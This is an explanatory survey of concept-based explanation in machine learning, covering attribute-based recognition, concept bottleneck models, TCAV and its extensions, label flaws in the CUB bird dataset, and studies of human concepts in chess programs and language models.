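# Concept-based explanations and concept bottleneck models

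## What concept-based explanation is and where it came from

Concept-based explanation is a branch of interpretable machine learning that describes what a neural network does in terms of concepts. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "striped chest" in a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" in an X-ray. Some methods examine networks that are already trained, while others build the network so that it must predict the concepts first and compute its answer from them. Most of the work concerns images, although researchers now also apply these methods to text and other data.

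Suppose a birdwatcher gives a photograph to a network that identifies birds, and it outputs "song sparrow". She asks whether the striped chest made a difference. An experienced birder could say in a sentence whether it affected her own identification, but answering the question for the network is harder because of how it computes.

### What the network computes

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The photograph enters as a list of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one photograph is the layer's activation, and each entry belongs to one unit, or neuron, of the layer. The activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.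 The last layer produces one number per species, called the class score or logit, and the network predicts the species with the highest score.

That last step is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds the results to a constant. If the activation had only two entries, 0.9 and 0.2, and the weights for "song sparrow" were 2 and −1 with a constant of 0.5, the score would be 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.1. A linear classifier can also answer a yes-or-no question, with "yes" for scores above zero. The points that score zero form a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the vector of weights points at right angles to it, towards the "yes" side.

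To train the network, engineers collect photographs with known species and define a training loss, a single number that grows as the network's scores depart from the right answers. They then change the weights in many small steps that lower the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to choose the direction of each step. A gradient lists how fast one quantity changes as each of several others changes slightly. Explanation methods more often use the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels or an activation. In the two-entry example, the gradient of the score is (2, −1), so raising the first entry by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2.

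When a network is trained to name species, its loss depends only on the species names, so no entry of any activation is guaranteed to stand for a concept such as stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this gap as one between two vector spaces. The network's state lies in a space whose axes are pixels and activations, while people think in a space whose axes are concepts. The paper treats an interpretation as a function from the first space to the second. This function need not be perfect, and it will never cover every concept a person might have.

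Before concept-based explanations, the usual way to explain an image classifier's decision was a saliency map, which uses gradients to mark how much each pixel of an image affects the class score. A map might highlight a sparrow's chest, but the viewer would still have to guess whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. When Kim and colleagues asked 50 people to judge from such maps whether a network relied more on a picture or on a caption printed in it, the participants answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

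### Explaining a trained network, or building a readable one

One of the two ways to give the birdwatcher her answer is a post-hoc explanation, which leaves the trained network unchanged. An analyst might collect pictures of striped things, use the activations they produce to find a "striped" direction, and measure whether moving the sparrow's activation in that direction raises the "song sparrow" score. This suits anyone who wants to keep a network that already works well, but it is hard to make sure that the explanation reflects what the network computes.

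The other way is to make the model interpretable by design, by choosing a structure before training that makes some of its computation readable. For the birdwatcher, such a model might first output a list of attributes ("striped chest: 0.9") and then compute the species from that list alone. She can read the list, set the striped chest to zero and see whether the species changes. But the step from pixels to "striped chest" is as opaque as before. Somebody also has to choose the attributes in advance and, in the original version of the method, label training photographs with them.

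In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give some evidence of the risks of the post-hoc approach. They trained an ordinary network to name bird species, then trained linear classifiers to recover 112 bird attributes from the activations of one of its late layers. The recovered attributes were wrong 9.3% of the time, against 3.1% to 3.4% for models that had learned the attributes from the start. The ordinary network may have encoded the attributes in a form that a linear classifier cannot pick up, but the result does show that a network can be good at naming birds without representing their attributes in a way that is easy to read.

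### Semantic attributes and classes without photographs

Concept-based explanations and concept bottleneck models both descend from work on visual attributes in computer vision. Feris, Lampert and Parikh (2017), in *Visual Attributes*, define these as semantic properties that categories share, such as "furry", "yellow" or "four-legged". An attribute must mean something to a person and be detectable in an image, which is nearly what researchers now ask of a concept. Early work on attributes addressed a limit of recognition systems, which could name only the categories for which someone had collected photographs, far fewer than exist in the world. It had little to do with explanation.

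In *Learning Visual Attributes* (2007), Ferrari and Zisserman taught a system to recognise "red", "striped" and "spotted" from the results of web image searches for those words. The system divided each image into segments of uniform appearance and modelled an attribute as a recurring pattern of segments. Stripes, for instance, are pairs of long, straight, parallel, adjacent segments in any two alternating colours. The photographs for "red" contained more white than red, so a system that modelled only those photographs would have learned "white". Ferrari and Zisserman avoided this by looking for patterns that were more typical of the search results than of a comparison set, where white was also common. They also pointed out that attributes are useful because what a system learns about stripes from zebras also applies to shirts.

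Two years later Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals with no training images at all, a task now known as zero-shot recognition. They started from an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal, and assembled more than 30,000 photographs to match it. The procedure has three steps:

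1. Train one classifier per attribute on animals that do have photographs.
2. For an animal without photographs, take its description from the table. A zebra has stripes and does not have paws.
3. Run the attribute classifiers on a new photograph and choose the animal whose description fits their outputs best.

People can do something similar. Feris and colleagues give the example of a reader who can pick out an elephant from the phrase "large gray animals with long trunks".

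Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, wanted recognition systems to describe objects as well as name them. They collected labels for 64 attributes on photographs of twenty everyday classes, then tested their system on twelve new classes. Given only a list of attributes for each new class, it identified 32.5% of the photographs correctly, about as well as a system trained on eight images per class without attributes. Guessing among the twelve classes would be right about 8% of the time.

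Their paper also describes two problems that concept-based methods still have. The first is that a classifier may learn something other than the concept it is named for. If every wheel in the training photographs is on a metal vehicle, a "wheel" classifier may learn to detect metal instead, and it will then fail on a wooden carriage. The correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71 in the original photographs and only 0.17 in a new set, yet the two classifiers' predictions on the new set still had a correlation of 0.56. Farhadi and colleagues reduced this to 0.28 by choosing image features that separated examples within each class, such as cars with visible wheels from cars without. This also raised accuracy from 25.2% to 32.5% on classes known only from a description.

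The other problem was that the 64 attributes were not enough. Even with every attribute labelled by hand, a simple classifier could tell the original classes apart only 74% of the time, because a cat and a dog may share every attribute on the list. Farhadi and colleagues added 1,000 unnamed distinctions that the computer found automatically. These recovered information but made the descriptions less readable, a tradeoff that designers of concept models still make.

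Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, came closest to the later design. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as hair colour, age and eyewear, and passed the outputs to a final classifier that decided whether two photographs showed the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, this cut the error rate of the best earlier method by 23.92%. Crowdworkers produced more than 125,000 labels in a month for under $5,000, counting only those on which three workers agreed. Because many cues to identity have no short description, Kumar and colleagues also trained classifiers for resemblance to particular people's eyes, noses or mouths. The two kinds together cut the error by 31.68%.

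### End-to-end networks and the return of concepts

From about 2012, deep networks trained end to end, from pixels to label with no named concepts in between, overtook these systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues recall that this left many researchers with the impression that a model had to give up accuracy to be interpretable in terms of concepts. Data also played a part, because the standard attribute datasets had too few images to train the leading deep networks from scratch, as *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) notes.

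Attributes were still useful where photographs were scarce. Feris and colleagues point out that ImageNet, the large image collection on which many of these networks were trained, has 30 mushroom categories with 1,000 images each, while nature has more than ten thousand mushroom species. A chapter of their book examines whether attributes remained useful alongside deep features and concludes that this depends on how complex the task is.

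Deep networks brought a new problem, because nobody could say what their layers represented. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested the units of trained networks one at a time, using images labelled for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each unit, the method finds the image regions where the unit is most active and compares them with the regions labelled for each concept. The score is the area the two sets share, divided by the area that either covers. If a unit's regions and the "striped" regions each cover 1,000 pixels and have 200 in common, the score is 200/1,800, or about 0.11. The method names a unit after a concept if their score is high enough.

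The same activations can be described along any set of directions, so Bau and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that a random mixture of units would match concepts as often as a single unit does. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, reports that units are significantly more interpretable than this hypothesis predicts. However, the method can find only concepts in its labelled collection, and because it tests each unit alone, it can miss a concept that a network spreads over many units.

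Kim and colleagues removed both restrictions in 2018 with the concept activation vector (CAV). A CAV is a direction in a layer's activations, learned from examples of the concept, so it can draw on all the layer's units. The user supplies the examples, and in one test 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The network does not need retraining. But a CAV can only reveal a concept the network has learned in some form, and it offers no simple way to correct the network when the network gets the concept wrong.

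The concept bottleneck model (CBM), named by Koh and colleagues in 2020, addresses this by teaching the network the concepts during training. They described it as a return to a "classic idea" and cited the work of Lampert and Kumar as earlier forms. Like the 2009 systems, the model predicts the concepts from the image and then the label from the concepts alone, but both parts can now be neural networks. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image, she can correct that value, and the predicted severity of arthritis changes with it. The loss of accuracy was also much smaller than before. On knee X-rays the CBMs did about as well as an ordinary network, and on bird photographs the best of them had an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

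What remained was the cost of labels, since the 2020 design needs a value for every concept on every training example. Foundation models, large models trained on broad data for general use, offered a way round this. A language model can propose a list of concepts for a task, and a vision-language model such as CLIP, trained on images with text, can score how well each phrase fits each image. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed the CBM literature and counted the papers by year:

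| Year | CBM papers in the survey |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 11 |
| 2024 | 33 |
| 2025 | 50 |

These are only the papers the survey covers, so they show the field's growth better than its size, and they leave out most post-hoc work. More than 80% use only images. Knab and colleagues link the growth to language and vision-language models, but add that the newer methods may simply replace one assumption with another, because instead of hand-made labels they need a pretrained model that connects words with images correctly.

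### The bird photographs

Much of this research uses one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, including several sparrows that differ only in details of pattern and colour. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes, grouped under headings such as back pattern, which includes solid, striped and multi-coloured. CUB began as a test for recognition. For example, *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification* (Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) used it alongside Lampert's animal dataset to compare zero-shot methods. Its attributes later made it the usual test bed for CBMs.

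Most CBM experiments on CUB use a processed version of its attribute labels. The original labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112.

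After this step, each species has a fixed row of 112 yes-or-no values, much like an animal in Lampert's table, so every song sparrow in the training data has the same chest labels whatever its photograph shows. A network trained on CUB could therefore in principle score well on "striped chest" by recognising the species and giving that species' value, without detecting any stripes. In the knee X-ray data, by contrast, two knees with the same grade of arthritis can have different concept values.

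## Choosing the concepts, and whether human concepts fit a network

To look for a concept such as "striped chest" in a network, or train a model to predict it, researchers must first define it in a form a computer can use. Cognitive science offers only a loose starting point. In *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023) note that there is no agreed definition of a concept. They describe concepts as mental representations that let people sort things into categories, talk about them and make sense of new situations. Machine learning researchers use at least five computable working definitions.

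| What the concept is | How a researcher gets it | What "striped chest" would be |
|---|---|---|
| An annotated label | People mark which inputs have the property | The photographs that annotators marked "striped chest" |
| A direction or region in activation space | A classifier learns to separate the activations of examples from those of other inputs | The direction that points towards the striped examples |
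| A cluster of image patches | Software cuts up images and groups the pieces that produce similar activations | A group of patches, unnamed until a person looks at them |
| A prototype | The model stores part of a training image and compares new images with it | The chest of one particular sparrow |
| A text description paired with a model variable | A vision-language model scores how well a phrase fits an image | The score for the phrase "a bird with a striped chest" |

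The same word can name one concept if concepts are defined as labels, but two if they are defined as directions. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same network to learn a concept activation vector (CAV) for "rock" from each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both vectors detected rocks reasonably well, scoring 92.6 and 82.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But their cosine similarity was −0.024, which means they were nearly at right angles (vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point the same way score 1). Across 32 such concepts, the average cosine similarity was below 0.1.

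A CAV depends heavily on the pictures used to compute it, so "the rock direction" is an incomplete description unless the analyst also says which pictures were used. The network may still represent rocks, since many different directions can separate the same examples in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### When a machine's concept matches a person's

None of the five definitions guarantees that a concept's name means the same thing to a reader as it does in the machine. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) try to define exactly what such a match requires. In their account, a person and a machine observe the same input, and each turns it into a set of variables. The person's variables are understandable to that person, though not to everybody. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. A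 machine variable is interpretable when the person can apply one of her own names to it without changing the name's meaning.

Marconato and colleagues compare this to a game with knobs. Suppose the input is a picture of a simple object, and the person has one knob for its size and another for its colour. She turns the knobs and watches the machine's variables. She can name a variable safely if it meets two conditions:

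1. The variable responds to one knob only, and stays the same while she turns the others.
2. As she turns that knob in one direction, the variable on average moves in one direction too.

In symbols, each machine variable M must equal μ(H, N), where H is a single human concept, N is random noise, and the average of μ over the noise either always rises or always falls as H increases.

A variable that mixes colour with shape is not interpretable, because a person cannot tell which name to give it. A variable that depends only on size can also fail. Suppose it is 0.2 for small objects, 0.9 for medium ones and 0.5 for large ones. Its value identifies the object's size, but a person could not guess how it will change when the object grows. Earlier work often treated a representation as interpretable if it was "disentangled", meaning that each variable carries information about one underlying factor.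 Marconato and colleagues ask for more, because the size variable is disentangled but still hard to interpret.

They also allow concepts that do not match one to one. A machine might record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks in terms of left–right and up–down. Neither machine variable corresponds to a single human one, but together they correspond to the human pair, and a person who can follow the conversion can still name them "position". Concepts can also affect each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a person who turns up the temperature should see the machine's colour variable change.

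Alignment, the match between the concepts in a model or explanation and human concepts, is separate from faithfulness, which is about whether the extracted concepts reflect what the network computes. A post-hoc explanation can use "striped chest" exactly as a birdwatcher would and still be wrong about the network. Alignment also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a reader may be confused or have too much to read. A perfect match is often unnecessary. For example, a model that sorts apples by ripeness needs a good match for "red" but not for "blue".

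This is hard to apply. It requires changing one property of an input and nothing else, which is easy with computer-drawn shapes but hard with photographs of birds. According to Marconato and colleagues, no existing measure of alignment suits concepts that depend on one another, and any such measure needs labels from the people who will read the explanations.

### Choosing examples and a list of concepts

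Most researchers use whatever labelled photographs they can find. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of photographs matters, along with the choice and number of concepts. The network they explained was an image classifier that assigns each photograph to one of 365 kinds of scene.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how the choice of photographs affects an explanation by explaining the same network twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. For each scene, they fitted a weighted sum that predicts the network's answer from the objects labelled in a picture. With ADE20k, the objects that counted most for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". Network Dissection, which names single units after concepts, was also unstable. It gave 60 of 123 units very different names with the two collections, including one unit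 named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The collections differ a good deal in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers advise using photographs similar to those the network learned from, but they acknowledge that few collections with concept labels exist.

They then compared how hard the concepts and the classes are to learn. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that a network can detect beds at least as easily as bedrooms. For each concept they trained a linear classifier on the activations of a standard image network and scored it by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones, adjusted for how rare the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts that researchers commonly use to explain scenes and 37.5% for the scenes themselves.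 On the bird dataset CUB it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five main concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This may be too strict, because toilets, showers and bathtubs could each be hard to detect and still identify a bathroom together, since a photograph only has to show some of them. Still, a network that often misses toilets is unlikely to rely on "toilet" as heavily as the explanation suggests.

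In their last experiment, they recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each one ten photographs. Most participants saw a list of concepts, marked which ones were present and then guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of a list of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that participants recognised | Correct guesses of the network's answer |
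|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | n/a | 60.0% |

Longer lists of concepts took more time and made people worse at spotting the concepts, without making them better at predicting the network's output. The advantage over plain examples was under five points, small next to the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points). When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a limit of 32 concepts. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for faults in a model might accept a longer list.

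Even so, 32 is far below the 112 concepts of the usual CUB models. Some researchers have therefore used shorter lists. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used six concepts in each of their user studies to limit mental effort. But a short list may leave out information the label depends on. Asking a language model to write the list, as many newer methods do, saves labour but does not remove these problems.

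### Labels that describe the species

A good list of concepts also needs accurate labels, and CUB's have a known flaw. Koh and colleagues gave every image of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote, so a sparrow photographed from behind can still be labeled "striped chest".

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured the size of the problem. They compared the species-level labels with the annotators' original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on about 82% of all pairs of image and concept. Restricting the comparison to cases where the annotator had chosen "definitely" raised this only to about 84%. There are three reasons for the mismatch:

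- Pose, distance or an obstacle hides many features, especially on the wings and tail.
- The majority vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females.
- The annotators made mistakes. Some marked body and tail features on photographs that show only a head.

A model that reported only what the annotator saw in each photograph would score about 82% against the species-level labels. The CBM that Saralajew and colleagues trained scored 94.8%, so it must be predicting features that are typical of the species even when the photograph does not show them. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a model detects the concepts it names.

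Species accuracy has a similar problem. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers only the original yes-or-no labels for each photograph, the best one identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Their CBM, using the images, reached 72.6%. The 37.5% is a rough reference and not a ceiling, because annotators' errors lower it and images can contain gradations that the labels miss. But the large gap raises the question of what else the CBM uses.

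To find out where concept predictions come from, they built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and checked whether the patch lay near the right part of the bird. When the model learned from species-level labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the best guide to the species, so the model used it as a substitute for the chest and wings. This fails the knob test of Marconato and colleagues, because the score for a wing feature changes when the head does. Learning from the per-photograph labels helped only partly. The figure for body concepts rose to 46%, but the figure for head concepts fell to 59%, and tail and leg concepts remained poor, at 8% and 4%.

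### Human concepts in a chess program

Even with good examples and accurate labels, a network might represent its task in terms that have no human equivalent. Chess is a good place to check this, because players have a large vocabulary for it and one of the strongest programs, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned the game by playing only against itself.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They found that many could be predicted accurately from the activations after training, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for human-like play. Many of the concepts became predictable at about the time the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. This is the best evidence that people and networks can arrive at similar concepts independently. However, it shows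 only that the activations contain the information, and the program may not use it to choose moves.

A later study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), found more mixed results in a different program, a grandmaster-level transformer (the type of network behind language models). Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. If that holds generally, human concepts describe how such networks represent the board better than how they select moves.

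*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) looks for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, and looks for concepts by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines it considered and rejected. The method searches for a direction v in the activations such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ comes from a preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one, and favours directions with few non-zero entries. It then keeps a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero learns to play the corresponding moves when trained on examples of it, and if the concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

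They then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world title in some form of chess. Each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three stages. They solved puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's choices for them, and then solved new puzzles built on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first. The result shows that some of the knowledge encoded in the network was new to these players and could be learned. Because the study had only four players and no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, it gives little evidence of how much of the gain came from the concepts themselves.

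### New words, or concepts by design

The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, since the concepts had no names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such concepts should be named. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, even where a familiar word seems to fit both. When researchers find a unit in a language model that tracks whether a text is positive or negative, and call it the "sentiment neuron", they invite readers to assume that it matches human ideas of sentiment. A new word would remind everyone that its meaning still has to be worked out. Words also tend to settle at a useful level of detail, because people stop using those that are too specific or too vague.

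Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary language could convey any machine concept, but they think such descriptions are impractical. People could describe a house each time without the word "house", but they could not then easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They answer another objection, that larger models will come to think more like people, by arguing that models which surpass people will have more concepts that people lack. They cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that surprised expert players.

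They also tested the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and used pairs of better and worse answers to adjust only the numbers that represent that word, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used. Without a new word, Gemma never kept to the requested length on the test instructions, but it did so far more often with a word for keeping to length. They tested a word for variety by asking Gemma to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Uniformly random guessing would find it within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, and even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. Its guesses became much more varied with the new word.

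These two words express human concepts to the model. A third experiment worked in the other direction, with a new word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. When prompts used the word to request an "extremely good" response, Gemma rated the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they requested an "extremely not good" one. The good answers were effusive, and the bad ones included refusals. These differences are easy to describe in plain English, so the experiment shows that a learned word can work, but not that one was needed.

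Some machine concepts may be hard to capture with a single name for a different reason. A CAV represents a concept as one direction, along which an input can have more or less of it. But Sunday is next to Monday, so putting the days of the week in order along a line would place two neighbouring days at opposite ends. A circle fits better but needs two dimensions, and some language models do arrange the days in a circle in their activations. The human concept is familiar, so the problem is the search for a single direction. The block-by-block naming of Marconato and colleagues would handle this case.

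Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, instead takes the mismatch as a reason for developers to build concepts into language models rather than look for them afterwards. Part of the argument concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Only a fraction of the entries reappear when researchers retrain these networks from a different random start. Shani classifies the alternatives by whether concepts come from the model itself or from outside, such as from a database of facts, and by how they enter. They can enter through the training objective, the architecture, the way the model generates text or an analysis after training. CBMs, for example, introduce concepts through the architecture.

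This position paper has no experiments, and Shani acknowledges that design would leave some problems unsolved. Even with explicit concepts, a model may lack the reliable rules people use to combine concepts when they understand a phrase they have never heard. If developers fix the concepts too early, the model could also miss distinctions it would otherwise have learned. It is still unclear how to tell a concept the model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with it.

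A list of human concepts would be strong evidence that existing vocabulary is enough if it was written before anyone examined the network and predicted the network's behaviour on new inputs about as well as the network's own activations do, in late layers as well as early ones. A failed search for a concept is harder to interpret, because the examples may have been poor. The best evidence for new vocabulary would be a variable that reappears in a retrained network and predicts behaviour that no combination of existing terms can predict. People who learn the variable should also do better than people who read a careful description of it in ordinary words, a comparison the grandmaster study did not include.

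## Testing a trained network for a concept with concept activation vectors

After choosing a concept and collecting pictures that show it, an analyst can test a trained network for that concept, usually with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Kim and colleagues published TCAV and the concept activation vector (CAV) together. TCAV gives one number for a whole class, such as how consistently stripes raise a network's "zebra" score.

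### The procedure

For stripes and zebras, the analyst takes these steps:

1. She gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. She trains a linear classifier to separate the striped activations from the random ones.
4. She takes the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, and scales it to length 1. This is the CAV, v.
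5. For each zebra picture x, she computes the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, h is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and ∇h is its gradient. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves slightly along v.
6. She counts the zebra pictures with S(x) above zero and divides by the number of zebra pictures. This share is the TCAV score.
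7. She repeats the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and runs a t-test on whether the average score differs from 0.5.

A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra picture. A score near 0 means it almost never does, and 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Step 7 is necessary because any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a CAV. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but it failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

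A small effect can pass the test. If 500 TCAV scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 and passes, although the concept on average raises the class score for barely more than half the pictures. The test also varies only the random pictures, so a fault in the concept pictures affects every run.

Kim and colleagues also describe a relative CAV, which uses pictures of rival concepts instead of random pictures as negative examples. The negative examples for stripes might be dotted and meshed textures. Relative CAVs help distinguish related concepts such as brown and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs point in similar directions.

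### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two units, the class has five pictures, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). Picture A has gradient (1, 0.5), so its sensitivity is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. The last column shows what happens if a new set of random pictures turns the CAV by about seven degrees, to (0.5, 0.866).

| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity, CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity, CAV (0.5, 0.866) |
|---|---|---|---|
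| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| B | (−1, 0.5) | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| C | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| D | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| E | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

The score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because picture D's sensitivity changes sign, although it moves by only 0.07. The average sensitivity rises only slightly, from 0.252 to 0.258. The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so picture D initially counts as much as picture A, even though its sensitivity is about one-seventeenth as large.

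### What the first tests found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, another standard image classifier. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others suggested bias, such as the high relevance of the concept "female" to the class "apron", though neither network was trained on gender labels.

Such results are plausible, but they don't prove the scores are right, since nobody knows what these networks rely on. The researchers therefore built a test where the answer was approximately known. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. To see what a network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions, which should stay high only if it had learned to use the picture itself.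 They made one CAV for the picture and one for the caption, and compared the scores with the measured accuracy.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores showed this too. For cucumbers, the cue they relied on depended on the captions. As more captions were wrong, accuracy without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is good evidence that TCAV can detect which of two very different cues a network uses. It is harder to distinguish cues that usually occur together, such as a bird's head and its chest.

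The saliency-map study, in which people did little better than guessing, used two of these networks. Each person completed six tasks, covering three classes and two kinds of map, and rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales. In more than half of the conditions, the two ratings did not differ significantly or were higher for the wrong cue. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The study shows that saliency maps mislead people, but it did not test whether TCAV scores help them, because nobody was shown those scores.

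The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that threatens sight, from 0 to 4 using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, aneurysms also had a fairly high score, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. This matched a known error, since the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted the network to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

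### Extensions for concepts that TCAV handles badly

TCAV treats a concept as either present or absent, but a pathologist may care about a continuous measurement, such as the size of a cell nucleus. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces TCAV's classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the network's activations. The regression's coefficients form a regression concept vector, which points towards larger values of the measurement.

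They also replace the count of positive signs with a score called Br, which equals R² × (mean sensitivity ÷ standard deviation of the sensitivities). R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. They divide the Br scores by the largest absolute value, so the scores run from −1 to 1. A concept scores near zero if the layer barely encodes it or if its effect varies widely between pictures.

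Regression concept vectors were tested on a network that detects tumours in patches of breast lymph node tissue. Higher contrast in the texture of the nuclei pushed the network towards "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. A texture measure called correlation pushed it the other way, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The regression for the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape, was unstable, which suggests its vector was close to random. The TCAV test still gave it a p-value of 0.01, while the test on Br gave 1.0.

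**Scattered concepts.** A CAV also assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concept from everything else. Suppose the activations for tigers and zebras lie at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two. A straight line can cut off any one animal, so the network can name all four, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the other two. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) therefore uses a classifier with a curved boundary, which can mark several separate clusters as "striped". Its TCAR score is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the concept's region.

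They compared both scores with the share of each class that human annotators labeled as having the concept. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

For example, TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black. But the comparison favours TCAR because TCAR measures how often a concept appears in a class, while TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the class score. A network could represent black wings perfectly without using them to classify the bird. Because CUB's concept labels are the same for every image of a species, a concept region could also score well by identifying the species instead of the concept.

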